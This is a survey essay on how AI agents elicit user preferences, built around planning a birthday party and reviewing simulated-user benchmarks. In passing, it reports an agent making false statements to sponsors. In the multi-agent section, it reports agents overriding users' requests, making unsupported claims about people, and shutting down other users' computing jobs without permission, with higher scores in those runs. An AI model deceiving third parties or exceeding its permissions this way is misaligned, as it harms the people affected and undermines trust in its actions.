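An agent that learns from behavior will have trouble recognizing these cases. Someone who commits to the hall will probably choose it again, as if they had always preferred it, while someone who drifts may choose the hall this year and the garden next year, as if they didn't care. Villiger suggests looking for signs of parity instead: the options differ in the kind of value they offer, neither kind dominates, and several explanations fit the person's choices equally well. Nobody has tested whether an agent can do this reliably, and philosophers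 disagree about whether parity exists. Some think the person is just missing information, or that "better" is too vague to settle the case.

Villiger expects parity mainly in large decisions such as choosing a career, so most party choices are probably easier. An agent should first check for missing facts, such as whether the old friends are free that weekend. If the user has the facts and is still torn, more photographs and questions about how much each factor matters will only take up their time. The agent can describe what each choice would mean, say that none seems better than the others, and leave the decision to the user.

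### Counting the guests

The plan affects other people besides the user. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish direct alignment, in which an AI system pursues the goals of the person operating it, from social alignment, which takes into account everybody the system affects. The two conflict when a plan that suits the user harms others. An agent might ask six caterers to hold the date for free and cancel five of them a week before the party. This sensibly keeps the user's options open, but each of the five may have turned down other work. Korinek and Balwit think such conflicts usually need outside rules as well as better-designed systems. Examples of such rules include a cancellation fee and a hall's requirement that music stop at eleven.

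The guests may also disagree. Suppose the agent has ratings out of 10 from four guests. The party is a surprise for the sister, so the agent has guessed her rating by asking people who know her.

| Guest | Garden | Restaurant | Village hall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sister | 9 | 7 | 7 |
| Friend | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Cousin | 9 | 6 | 7 |
| Uncle | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| Grandmother | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| **Average** | **7.2** | **6.0** | **6.6** |
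| **Lowest** | **1** | **4** | **6** |

The garden has the highest average rating, but the grandmother can't manage the steps. An agent following a rule that protects the worst-off guest would pick the hall, where nobody's rating is below 6.

The best-known argument for adding up ratings is a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss. It assumes that each person, and whoever decides for the group, has preferences consistent enough for a utility function to represent. If the decision-maker must also prefer anything that everybody prefers, the group's utility has to be a weighted sum of individual utilities:

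U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Harsanyi argued separately that they should be equal, because someone who didn't know which of these people they would be should assume an equal chance of being each one. Equal weights favor the garden here, but the hall scores higher if the grandmother's rating counts more than 1.6 times as much as anyone else's. With equal weights in a party of 20, her rating would matter even less, since a drop from 9 to 1 in one guest's rating lowers the average by only 0.4.

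Protecting the worst-off guest can reward guests for lying about their preferences. The friend likes the restaurant better than the hall, and could get it by falsely rating the hall 3, because the restaurant would then have the highest minimum rating. Both rules also assume that a 6 from one guest means the same as a 6 from another, which is doubtful if the uncle complains about everything.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest treating ratings as information about what matters, without assuming that any formula for combining them defines the right answer. They also note that the people most affected by a harm tend to know most about it. The grandmother's rating of 1 is therefore a reason to ask her what is wrong, and her answer may be more useful than either formula. If hiring a ramp would raise her rating of the garden to 7, the garden would average 8.4 with a minimum of 7, making it the best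 choice under both rules.

### What the user may decide for others

A host can reasonably choose the date, budget, menu and guest list without the guests' agreement, because they are free to stay away. The host has less freedom when the plan uses other people's money, time or private information. The host can't have the agent promise that a brother will drive four people home unless he agrees, or charge each guest £20 unless the guests agree. The agent should also be careful with what guests tell it about their health. The caterer needs to know that one meal must contain no nuts, but seldom needs the guest's medical history.

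Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of an AI system that copies published stories. If most people would enjoy it, a simple count of preferences favors copying, but there is a case for letting the copyright holders refuse. People planning a party could have a similar veto over what belongs to them. An aunt could refuse the use of her garden, but she couldn't stop everyone else from going to the hall because she finds it ugly.

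Gabriel warns against automatically counting preferences about how other people live. If a user wants a cousin to come without his boyfriend, that preference would also affect the user's own satisfaction with the evening. The agent can send whatever invitation the user chooses, but it shouldn't give the cousin a false reason, such as a shortage of chairs. It should also tell suppliers the truth, whatever the user would like them to believe. One agent, Gaskell, has already made false statements to potential sponsors of its party.

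An agent helping to plan a surprise party for the user's sister can't ask for her consent without ruining the surprise. It can ask the user or the sister's partner how she has reacted to surprises before. If she hates them, the agent can suggest telling her about the dinner and keeping only the guest list secret.

### One shared agent or one each

So far a single agent has worked for the host, but guests may soon send their own agents to negotiate. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested what happens when several people's agents share a task. In the personal-assistant tests, groups of 4, 8 or 16 simulated users arranged a food order, a restaurant reservation or a trip. Each of the 25 scenarios included one explicit request from one user, such as having only a side dish or paying more than an even share so that others could pay less. Nine of these requests concerned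 safety, such as a user's need to eat early because of medication. The researchers checked whether the final order or booking honored the request.

A single agent that served all the users honored it about twice as often as a team in which each user had their own agent, even though the team's agents could message each other. Teams that couldn't communicate rarely honored it.

Much of the trouble seems to have been timing. In 94% to 99% of the team runs that ended in an order or booking, somebody had sent the request to the agent that completed it. But that agent could see the message at the decisive moment in only 47% to 67% of those runs, depending on the model. Agents that could see it followed the request 56% to 68% of the time, compared with 19% to 36% for those that couldn't. Agents also overrode one another. In 65% to 77% of team runs, at least one agent made a change that went against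 the request, such as removing the dish the user had asked for. In more than half the team runs with Claude models, an agent made a claim about a person that its information didn't support. These judgments were made by Claude Opus 5, one of the models tested, and the researchers hadn't checked them against people's. Paliskara and colleagues don't claim that the overrides or the unsupported claims caused the lower success rate.

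They then reran failed cases with possible fixes. Letting only a lead agent check out helped no more than a plain rerun. Blocking checkout until the agent had read all its messages fixed 73% of the failed cases with Claude Opus 5 and 62% with Claude Sonnet 5, compared with 46% and 30% for a plain rerun. For the birthday, this suggests that an agent should read every reply from the guests before it pays the caterer.

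In a simulated clinic where agents booked urgent appointments, teams of separate agents with better instructions outperformed the single agent. But a group's total score can mislead. In a third set of tests, where agents shared a computing budget, some models' agents shut down or shrank other users' jobs without permission several times per run. The runs in which this happened usually had higher total scores than runs of the same scenario in which it didn't.

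The personal-assistant tests measured whether one reasonable request survived, so they provide little evidence about whose wish should win when two reasonable requests conflict. The shared agent in those tests also worked equally for everyone, whereas an agent planning the birthday works for the host. A guest who tells it about a tight budget or an illness may not want the host to know. A single agent for the whole party would need rules about what it may pass on, and the guests would need to know those rules before answering its questions.

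## Tests with simulated users: finding out what the user wants

Most tests of whether an agent can find out unstated wishes use a simulated user, which is a language model or simpler program that plays the person with the errand. The tester writes a hidden profile of the user's wishes and sets rules for when the simulated user reveals each one. The profile might include, for example, a wish for an informal party and the fact that the user's sister hates sitting at the head of a table. The agent sees only the opening request. It exchanges messages with the simulated user and proposes a plan, and a program scores the plan against the profile.

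This gives the tester an answer key, which no real user can provide, and lets the tester try many agents on exactly the same user. But the profile and the rules are a theory of how people know what they want, so an agent's score depends partly on that theory.

### Users who can answer any question

In the simplest design, the user knows everything they want but hasn't said it. *UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used this design for travel bookings. The agent had to choose options such as flights, hotels or restaurants for a simulated traveler, who at first gave only the basics of the trip. If the agent asked about the right subject, the traveler revealed a preference, always indirectly. Someone who wanted a direct flight might say "I always keep my schedule packed tight". If the agent made no progress for several turns, the traveler revealed a preference anyway.

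For each part of the trip, an agent scored 1 for the best option, 0.8 for another option that met every preference and 0 for any other. GPT-4o had the highest average score, 0.33, and no model uncovered much more than a quarter of the preferences by asking. When agents could submit several options for each part of the trip and only the best one counted, GPT-4o's score rose to 0.71, even though it uncovered fewer preferences. Qian and colleagues attribute such gains to guessing. An agent that sends the birthday user twelve venues may include the right one without learning anything about the user.

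Those models are long out of date, but the design is still in use. *UserRL* (2025) turned the travel tasks into a training environment. *PRIME* (Wang and Jiang, 2026) used that environment, among others, for an agent that keeps written notes on what worked in earlier conversations. The paper gives pairing related questions, such as venue and head count, as an example of a good strategy, and writing a full itinerary without asking anything first as an example of a failure.

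Both lessons make sense when the user has an answer to everything. Saracay and colleagues object that with such a user, an agent's best strategy is to ask as many questions as possible at the start. A real user who had never thought about table layout might answer anyway, and the agent would record a guess in the specification as if it were a firm preference.

### Users who need examples or explanations

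In their sweater study, Saracay and colleagues distinguished between features that people can state when asked, features they have to see and features that need an explanation. They built their own test, CoShop, on this distinction. The study's 25 participants were mostly young people recruited by word of mouth, so its results may not hold for other shoppers.

Each simulated shopper in CoShop has one target item, taken from a real person's records. It is the last garment that person bought from H&M, or the last film or book they rated at least four stars out of five. CoShop has 100 shoppers for each kind of product. At the start, a clothes shopper knows only about 4 of the roughly 37 features that matter for the target.

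After each message from the agent, a language model sorts what the agent did into questions, examples and explanations, and notes which features came up. Questions make the shopper aware only of preferences they could state. Examples also work for features the shopper needs to see, and explanations also work for features the shopper needs explained. After at most five turns, the agent searches the catalog and recommends five items. The shopper picks one, using only the preferences they have become aware of. The agent succeeds if the shopper picks the target item, so it has to find that item and teach the shopper enough to recognize it.

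Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the target 94.3% of the time when it received all the preferences at the start. In conversation, it and the shopper found the target only 27.6% of the time. GPT-5.2 succeeded 57.0% of the time with shoppers who could answer every question, and 27.7% with shoppers who sometimes needed examples or explanations. The highest score any model got on a kind of product was GPT-5.2's 56% on clothes, while the best score on books was 20%. The test covered five models, and stronger ones have come out since.

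The agents typically asked six to ten questions per conversation and showed the shopper several items. But none volunteered explanations, even though their instructions summarized the three kinds of feature. GPT-5.2 ended 37% of its conversations after two turns, and it used a fifth of its questions to confirm something the shopper had already said. When agents described an item, they often repeated the features the shopper had already mentioned. Similarly, an agent might show the birthday user a photograph of the garden and point out that it is free and seats 20, which the user knew, without mentioning that the only toilet is up two flights of stairs.

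The researchers tried two remedies on two of the models, GPT-4.1 mini and gpt-oss-120b. They first gave the agents the shopper's purchase history, which they thought might reveal some preferences without the agents having to ask, but both models scored lower with it on all three kinds of product. They then replaced the agents' descriptions of items with complete lists of catalog features. GPT-4.1 mini's average score rose from 36% to 46%, and gpt-oss-120b's from about 19% to 30%. The gain might be smaller with real shoppers, because a simulated shopper can take in dozens of features from one message and a real one would skim.

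Shoppers also chose better when they had more information. On clothes, GPT-5.2 put the target among its five recommendations 65% of the time, but the shopper picked it only 56% of the time. When the researchers gave the shoppers full descriptions and all their own preferences, the shoppers chose the target more often than the agents ranked it first. So an agent with five possible caterers has good reason to give the facts on each, not just recommend its favorite.

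These scores don't estimate how often real shopping conversations fail. If a shopper picks a different sweater that they would like just as much, that counts as a failure. In the test, the features a shopper can state also depend on how their past purchases compare with the catalog. They can state a preference for a feature that appears in their purchases unusually often, but they need examples if it appears about as often as chance would predict, and an explanation if it appears less often.

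This rule produces some odd simulated users. The researchers use price as an example of something anyone can state, but 60 of the 100 clothes shoppers need examples before they can name a price, and 26 need an explanation. All 100 book shoppers need an explanation before they can have a view on the author. The sweater study supports three kinds of feature, but not this way of assigning them. The language model that sorted the agents' messages also classified only 74% of questions correctly, so agents may not have received credit for some good ones.

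### Treating the request as a hypothesis

In CoShop the opening request is incomplete, but everything in it is true of the target. Zhang and colleagues study requests that rule out plans the user would gladly accept. In their test, ReSHAPE, the agent must revise the specification before a separate planning program searches for a plan. Some requirements are fixed, such as the destination and the dates. Others, such as a minimum restaurant rating, may sound just as strict, but the user would trade them for something better. The agent should treat these as hypotheses about what the user would accept, and test them.

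To record a trade-off, the agent can write a condition with an exception:

cᵢ or (cᵢ⁻ and cⱼ)

Here cᵢ is the original condition, cᵢ⁻ is a looser version of it, and cⱼ is a condition on another attribute that makes up for the difference. In the paper's example, the traveler asks for restaurants rated at least 3.8 but would accept 3.3 or more if meals average under $30. A party specification could require a venue costing no more than £800, or no more than £850 if the price includes the washing-up.

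The simulated user has six hidden preferences, which add up to a score for every possible plan, much as the weighted table did for the three venues. The user accepts any plan that scores about as high as the best one their original request allows, or higher, unless it breaks the one condition they won't give up. The agent can ask questions or show plans up to ten times in total, and the user gives short replies in ordinary language, with no numbers.

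Zhang and colleagues judge a revised specification by its precision and recall. Precision is the share of allowed plans that the user would accept, and recall is the share of acceptable plans that the specification allows. One of their cases is a three-day trip for two from Newark to Savannah. The specification limits the total to $1,400 and calls for restaurants that list no more than two cuisines on average, which only 3 of the 23 restaurants do. The traveler cares little about how many cuisines a restaurant lists but a lot about meal prices, which the request doesn't include. The traveler would accept 51,915 of the roughly 7.4 million possible plans.

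| Specification | Plans it allows | Acceptable plans among them | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original request | 20 | 7 | 35% | 0.01% |
| After ten questions | 20 | 7 | 35% | 0.01% |
| After the agent revised it alone | 6,560 | 1,646 | 25% | 3% |
| Reference revision | 2,680 | about 2,170 | 81% | 4% |
| After showing five pairs of plans | 14,420 | 7,784 | 54% | 15% |
| After showing ten single plans | 47,420 | 19,301 | 41% | 37% |

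The reference revision adds only the hidden trade-off, allowing up to six cuisines if meals are cheap. The table uses plain counts, but for their overall results, Zhang and colleagues give more weight to plans that the user would clearly accept or clearly reject.

Across 88 travel requests, the planner found an acceptable plan 12% of the time from the original specification and 55% of the time from the reference revision. With revisions by 14 agent systems, the rate ranged from 10% to 47%. The systems' main weakness was recall. By the weighted measure, none of their revisions allowed more than 32% of the acceptable plans, compared with over 52% for the reference revision. On 87 shopping requests the systems did worse, at 13% or less. They spent about three-quarters of their actions asking questions or checking plans by themselves, and only a tenth showing the user a plan.

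To separate the method from the model, the researchers then restricted Gemini 3.6 Flash to one kind of interaction at a time. They compared the results on F₁, which combines precision P and recall R and is high only when both are:

F₁ = 2PR / (P + R)

Showing single plans that broke the current specification averaged 15.0 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 5.3 for asking, a gain of 9.7 points. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 the gain was 11.2 points. The planner also found acceptable plans more often, 35% of the time compared with 22% for Gemini. Most of the improvement came from the first few plans. After about four, recall kept rising, but the planner did no better, because it needs only one good plan and the agent was now accepting many bad ones. An agent planning a party could likewise start by showing two or three venues that break the request, then work out what to exclude.

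But the experiment doesn't show that plans beat every kind of question. Its rules allowed questions about only one attribute at a time, such as whether the traveler preferred more cuisines or fewer. The agent that asked ten questions about the Savannah trip learned that the traveler preferred fewer, which was true but didn't help. It wasn't allowed to ask whether they would accept more cuisines for cheaper meals, the sort of question decision analysts would recommend. Also, when Gemini was free to mix methods, 31% to 36% of its plans were acceptable, about the same as when it only showed plans. And the researchers kept only requests that hid a worthwhile trade-off, so the results don't indicate how common such requests are.

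Zhang and colleagues checked their simulated user with 20 students. Each student read descriptions of six travelers and chose, for each one, between a plan that met the traveler's request and a plan that broke it. When the plan that broke the request offered the trade-off the simulated user would accept, most students chose it for each of the six travelers. When it offered something the traveler didn't care about, most students kept to the request for five travelers and split evenly on the sixth. Individual choices matched the simulated user's 76% of the time. Because the students worked from a written description of someone else's tastes, the check shows that people draw similar conclusions from a profile, but not that people's own preferences follow one.

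### Training a model to help people form a wish

CoShop and ReSHAPE test existing models. *DISCOVERLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also uses its simulated user for training. This user has a tree of wishes that runs from broad to specific, and can only talk about the wishes they have reached so far. Someone who wants a poem about an animal may discover that they want it to be about a pet, and then about a cat. For the birthday, "relaxed" might lead to "outdoors", and "outdoors" to "one long table".

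The user discovers the next wish when the model asks about it directly or shows a draft that fits it. Asking "What kind of pet?" doesn't help somebody who hasn't thought of cats, but showing them a story with a cat in it does. Several drafts that come close but are wrong in different ways can also help the user discover a wish. During training, the model earns one point for each wish the user discovers and loses up to one point for long replies.

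Kim and colleagues trained two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, on stories, articles and drawings. On creative writing, the best trained version of Qwen helped simulated users discover 45.2% of the wishes that distinguished the models, compared with 39.0% for the same model with only written instructions. On articles, the trained versions of Llama did no better than the original. In a further test on 50 tasks of five kinds that weren't in the training, the score rose from 48.8% to 54.6%. Ten of those tasks were travel plans.

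They also ran a study with 75 people, who each wrote a story, poem or personal essay with one of three versions of Qwen. Of those who used the trained model, 84% rated the conversation 8 or more out of 10, compared with 80% for the original model and 72% for the model with written instructions. If each group had 25 people, those percentages represent 21, 20 and 18 people, so this measure alone is weak evidence. People who used the trained model were also more satisfied on average with both the conversation and the writing, and they finished sooner. One participant said the trained model "anticipated what I was thinking", but others found its options overwhelming.

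Some people who used the model with written instructions said the options it offered, one step at a time, gave them ideas of their own. Others said it wasted time before starting and was poor at following instructions, which is a useful warning for errands. In the simulated conversations, the best version of Qwen alternated between offering alternatives and improving a single draft. The original model nearly always kept revising one draft, while an early trained version offered new alternatives almost every time.

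### What the tests assume about the user

| Test | What the user knows at the start | How the agent finds out more |
|---|---|---|
| UserBench (Qian and colleagues) | Every preference | Asks about the right subject |
| CoShop (Saracay and colleagues) | A few features of one target item | Asks, shows or explains, depending on the feature |
| ReSHAPE (Zhang and colleagues) | How good every plan is, but not how to state a trade-off | Watches reactions to whole plans |
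| DiscoverLLM (Kim and colleagues) | A few broad wishes | Offers a fitting draft, a specific question or several near misses |

The last three tests all favor showing something concrete over asking a vague question, but for different reasons. CoShop builds in the assumption, based on the sweater study, that examples work where questions fail. In ReSHAPE, the user's tastes are settled from the start, and showing plans gets around a limit on what the agent may ask. In DiscoverLLM, a specific enough question can work as well as a draft. Asking the birthday user "Would you like one long table?" would therefore succeed in DiscoverLLM but fail in CoShop if layout is something the user has to see. Because each result depends so much on the test's own rules, the three together support showing less strongly than three separate experiments with people would. Still, the idea also makes sense in theory,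 since mock-ups can make a user's answer more reliable.

All four tests also assume that what the user wants exists before the conversation begins. This is closer to Plott's view that people discover their preferences than to Bettman, Luce and Payne's view that people construct them. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their assistant can bring out only wishes the user is already disposed toward, whereas a real user may start with no direction and form a wish from whatever the assistant suggests.

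### How real people differ

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people played airline and shop customers in 165 tasks, and 31 simulated users then did the same tasks with the same agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% when GPT-4o played the user. People were also less polite and more likely to complain. Simulated users tended to give names, dates and order numbers all at once, so the agent had less to find out. When the researchers told one simulator to behave more like the people in the study, some of its habits became more realistic, but it resembled people less overall.

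A tester can't correct for this by subtracting a few points from every score, because the errors run in both directions. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on similar shop tasks. With people in the United States, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had always failed with a simulated user, but only 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded with one 60% of the time. Changing the model that played the user moved the average success rate by up to 9 points. The simulated users also predicted results less accurately for speakers of African American Vernacular English, with whom the agent succeeded 39.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% for speakers of Standard American English.

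In both studies, people followed written instructions about what to return or book. We can therefore learn a lot from the results about how people talk to an agent, but much less about how they come to want one party over another.

**Changes of mind.** The simulated shoppers in CoShop and writers in DiscoverLLM never forget or reverse a preference once they discover it. Kim and colleagues checked this against their 75 real conversations and found a genuine reversal in only four. But those were writing tasks that took about 15 minutes. A user planning a party has weeks to change their mind, and may also have to pay a deposit or please a sister.

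Simulated users can also skip a change of mind that a real person went through. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) describes a person who, while setting up a voice assistant, accepted a Colombian voice, had problems with it, and then asked for a Mexican one that spoke faster. The simulated user asked for the faster Mexican voice straight away. An agent tested only on the simulated user would never face the harder task of noticing that a choice the user had accepted was no longer working.

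Some newer tests do include flexible or changing wishes. Users in *ACCORD* don't reveal that they would settle for less until the agent says it is having trouble, and they mention certain wishes only if the agent brings up exactly the right attribute. *EvoArena* (2026) changes most of a simulated person's own preferences one to five times, and *VitaBench 2.0* (2026) scatters signs of changing tastes through long histories of tasks such as ordering food and booking tickets. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) starts from a problem with a known answer and writes a conversation leading up to that problem, in which the user adds details, corrects earlier ones and switches tasks. GPT-5.5's accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 99.0% to 80.5% after six such steps. The tasks were mathematics, databases, search and programming, so the drop may be larger or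 smaller on errands, but an agent that loses track of corrections could easily book the venue the user has just rejected.

**Changes caused by the agent.** In these tests, the designers decide what the simulated user will come to want, and the agent can't change it. A flattering photograph of a restaurant can't make the user like restaurants more. The tests therefore can't detect whether an agent steers people toward whatever is easiest to book, and training on such users wouldn't discourage it. If a company applied DiscoverLLM's reward to real people, it could even encourage steering, because the model would earn a point for creating a wish as well as for uncovering one. Designers could build a simulated user who can be influenced, but they would have to decide how much a photograph changes someone's mind and which changes count as harm. Carroll and colleagues found weaknesses in every rule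 they examined for deciding which changes are harmful.

The simulated users in CoShop, ReSHAPE and UserBench don't give up on the agent. CoShop limits the agent to 20 questions, based on estimates of how many questions people will tolerate, but the shopper answers the last one as willingly as the first. ReSHAPE allows ten questions or plans and assumes the user stays for all of them. The traveler in UserBench volunteers a preference when the agent is getting nowhere, which is when many real people would leave. The human study of DiscoverLLM can't show when people would give up, because participants had to exchange at least eight rounds of messages. A user who gets a ninth question about table layout during a meeting may reply "just pick one", or stop answering and phone the restaurant themselves.

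## Tests with simulated users: choosing between asking and acting

CoShop and ReSHAPE don't penalize the agent for questions within the limit, so they can't measure whether a question was worth the user's time. Other tests penalize each question and let the agent decide when to stop asking. To decide well, the agent needs the inputs to a value-of-information calculation: how likely each possible wish is, and how good each plan would be for a user with that wish. Nobody can look these up for a task like planning a birthday party, so several recent methods have a language model estimate them.

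### How a language model values a question

REVOIR, the method of Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, starts by having the model write down several things the user might want and weight each by how well it fits the conversation so far. The model then proposes some actions and scores each one against each possible wish. For the birthday, the result might look like this:

| What the user may want most | Weight | Garden | Restaurant | Village hall |
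|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long conversations | 0.5 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Dancing until late | 0.3 | 3 | 2 | 9 |
| No work for the family | 0.2 | 2 | 9 | 4 |
| **Weighted average** | | **5.3** | **5.4** | **6.5** |

If the agent acts now, it should book the hall, which has an expected score of 6.5. Next, the model proposes questions and simulates how a user with each wish would reply. If it asks whether people will want to dance, there is a 30% chance of a yes, after which the hall scores 9. After a no, the restaurant becomes the best choice, with an expected score of about 6.9. The average is 7.5, which is 1.0 higher than if the agent acts without asking. Asking "What matters most to you about the evening?" would distinguish all three wishes and raise the average to 8.5. If answering the first question takes 0.3 off the score and answering the second takes off 0.8, the agent should ask the second.

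In REVOIR's question-answering tests, that burden depends on the user's word limit. It is zero for messages within the limit, then rises with length until, at twice the limit, it equals the value of a perfect answer. Dong and colleagues' method is similar, but the model outputs the probabilities directly and asks only yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions, so that it can consider every possible reply.

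The same model supplies the wishes, the weights, the replies and the scores, so a blind spot affects the whole calculation. If the model leaves out the possibility that the sister might hate surprises, a question about surprises will look worthless. The model may also generate clearer replies than people give, such as a definite preference for dancing where a real user would only say "relaxed".

### Flights, T-shirts and diagnoses

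A simpler rule is to keep asking until the model's confidence passes a threshold, such as 90%. Dong and colleagues compared their method with this rule and with asking a fixed number of questions. The tasks were booking flights, shopping, guessing an animal and diagnosing a disease. They tuned the two alternatives for each task and each penalty per question, but their own untuned method matched or beat the better alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

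The guessing tasks show that a fixed confidence threshold ignores how much a correct answer is worth. A correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correct animal, while the penalty per question was the same in both tasks. In one medical example, the model was 90% sure of irritable bowel syndrome after nine questions, but it was wrong. A 90% threshold would have stopped the questions there, but under the new method the model went on to a thirteenth question and changed its diagnosis to constipation. In an animal example, the new method stopped the questions after eight, when the model was 55% confident in its correct guess of an alpaca. Under the threshold rule, the model would have asked nine more questions and reached the same answer.

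In the flight task, the agent saw five earlier choices by a simulated user and had to pick which of three new flights the user would like best. With GPT-4.1 and a penalty of 0.01 per question, the method earned an average reward of 0.36 with about 1.5 questions, as much as an agent that always asked four. An agent that asked nothing earned 0.17. With a penalty of 0.05, the method asked fewer questions and earned 0.25 after subtracting the penalties. That still beat the tuned rules, but it would have earned 0.28 if it had kept asking as it did under the 0.01 penalty, so the model apparently underestimated the value of its questions.

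For the shopping task, the researchers cut details from requests, so that "buy a red Adidas t-shirt, size medium" might become "buy a t-shirt". The method only tied with the best threshold on this task. With GPT-4.1 and a penalty of 0.01 per question, both scored 0.60 after penalties, compared with 0.54 for asking nothing. At 0.05, asking nothing was slightly better than either. So whether an agent should ask about a T-shirt depends on whether the burden of a question on the user equals 1% or 5% of the value of a perfect purchase. Dong and colleagues assumed those figures, and also assumed that the fifth question is as much of a burden as the first.

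### Household tasks

ADAPT, a test by Patel and colleagues, is closer to an errand. The agent prepares meals in a simulated kitchen, described in text, for a user with hidden preferences such as non-dairy milk or having drinks served first. The score is the share of those preferences the finished meal satisfies.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran REVOIR on ADAPT with an unmodified Llama 3.1 70B. It satisfied 56% to 59% of preferences with about a fifth as many questions as a model that Patel and colleagues had trained to ask, which satisfied 44%. It beat an agent that always asked by about 6 points. REVOIR was helped by instructions that included profiles of some simulated users. The 59% is for users whose own profiles were included, so the 56% for new users is the fairer figure. Without any profiles, REVOIR satisfied 49.5% to 51.5%, about the same as the agent that always asked, with an eleventh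 as many questions.

Knowing what people usually want at parties could help an agent in a similar way. But the agent might then ask good questions for a typical family and none about how this family differs.

### When the user can correct the agent

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues studied corrections in a separate test where the agent answers ambiguous questions. The agent's answer was final in one version, while in the other the simulated user could say that the answer had missed the point and the agent could try again. REVOIR often assigned no value to asking first, because a wrong answer would bring a correction anyway. With a small Llama model, it was the only method for which the total number of questions and corrections fell when corrections were possible. The other methods asked more questions and needed more corrections.

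The same test showed that a model doesn't ask better questions just because it thinks for longer. The researchers ran GPT-5.4-mini at five levels of reasoning effort and let it decide when to ask. Above the "low" setting, it asked very few questions, and its answers improved only slightly and unevenly. Other reasoning models showed similar trends. The researchers attribute this to the models using the extra effort to improve their answer to the question as they understood it. An agent booking a restaurant might likewise work out the details without asking what kind of restaurant the user wants.

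Training can change this, at least where there is a correct answer. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, reward a model for asking questions whose answers make the correct final answer more likely. On questions about financial tables, their 7-billion-parameter model never asked for clarification before this training. Afterward, it asked in 87% of ambiguous cases and 26% of clear ones. Each training example needs a correct answer and a label for whether the request was ambiguous, and a request to plan a birthday party has neither.

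### How often current agents ask

These methods add extra calculation to a model. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models without it, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The agents used a web browser to do 74 tasks with fixed instructions. About half the tasks involved finding information on live websites, and the rest involved actions such as ordering food or booking a stay on replicas of real sites. Four kinds of simulated users, including older adults and people working to a deadline, restated each instruction in their own words and answered the agent's questions.

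GPT-6 Astra asked these users at least one question in 23% of its information runs and 54% of its action runs. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 12% and 49%. Most of the other models asked much less often, and Gemini 3.8 Flash never asked during an information task. When agents asked on action tasks, they were often following the user's instructions. Across all the models, they asked in 78% of the runs where the user had said they wanted to review something first, but in only 16% of those where the user had told them to go ahead.

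Only 24% of the 609 questions were about a requirement the user had left out. Another 53% were about something the user had already said, and the rest matched no requirement. The share about missing requirements was 15% for GPT-6 Astra and 27% for Claude Opus 5.5. Asking the birthday user to repeat the budget wouldn't help, but a question the test counts as irrelevant might still matter to a real person.

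To find out whether asking helps, Li and colleagues reran GPT-6 Astra and required it to ask at least one question before acting. It asked an average of 2.4 questions per run but completed 42.1% of the requirements in the simulated users' tasks, compared with 43.4% before, a difference well within chance. On action tasks where it started from the original, complete instructions, its success rate fell from 58% to 47%. Five tasks went from success to failure, and one went from failure to success. In all five failures, the simulated user had answered with a condition that wasn't in the instructions, such as a year for which the website had no data.

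In the main experiment, 78% of the simulated users' answers added details that weren't in the task, and 9% contradicted it. Some contradictions were errors that a real user wouldn't make about their own trip. But real people also form new wishes when asked a question. If the agent asks the birthday user "Should I confirm with you before I book?" and the user decides they would like that, a good agent will wait. The test would count the wait as a failure because it scores the result against the original instruction. The drop after forced questions is therefore weak evidence that asking real users does harm.

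In 60% of the runs that lost points, the agent worked on what the user asked for but got some of it wrong. Only 17% lost points solely on things the user had never mentioned, so missing information wasn't the main reason agents did worse with these users than with the original instructions. In another 11%, the agent had correctly stopped for a draft or review that the user wanted.

### How much a missing fact changes the plan

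*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a test, *Ask2Decide*, that points the other way. It has 43 planning problems, mostly in logistics and staffing, such as routing vans or scheduling nurses. The person making the request knows several facts that are in neither the request nor the records, for example that one van must be back by ten. Because a program can solve these problems, it can also calculate how much each missing fact matters.

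The measure is called regret. A plan's loss is 1 if nobody could carry it out, and otherwise the fraction by which it falls short of the best plan, up to a maximum of 1. For a missing fact h, the regret is

Δ(h) = min over plans x of max{loss of x if h is false, loss of x if h is true}

Suppose a hot buffet for the birthday costs £400 but needs the hall's kitchen, while a cold one costs £460. If the kitchen is closed, choosing the hot buffet gives a loss of 1 because it can't be served. If the kitchen is open, choosing the cold buffet wastes £60, a loss of 0.15. The cold buffet is the safest choice without asking, so the regret is 0.15. If the hall is the better venue anyway, the regret from not asking whether the restaurant's kitchen is closed is zero, even though that question sounds just as important.

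The measure also distinguishes facts that change the best decision from facts that only make the expected outcome worse. In a candy-making problem, correcting the price of glucose syrup cut the expected profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but left the best recipe unchanged, so asking about it had no value. Correcting the price of maltose did change the best recipe. Unlike the value of information, regret ignores how likely a fact is, so a one-in-a-thousand chance that a kitchen is closed would get the same weight as an even chance.

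Regret can also depend on what else the agent knows. In a problem about door-to-door rides, a 25-minute limit on each ride had no regret by itself but a regret of 0.141 once the agent knew the other missing facts. REVOIR and the method of Dong and colleagues look only one question ahead, so they could easily fail to ask about such a fact.

Tang and colleagues tested four models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. When the models had every fact from the start, 5% to 28% of their first plans were impossible to carry out, compared with 58% to 98% when they had to ask for facts. Three of the models asked regularly, and they learned 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered but also 32% to 41% of similar-sounding facts that changed nothing. The small gap between the two rates disappeared on the larger problems, where GPT-6.1 Sol asked about 11 questions per problem and still learned only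 37% of the important facts.

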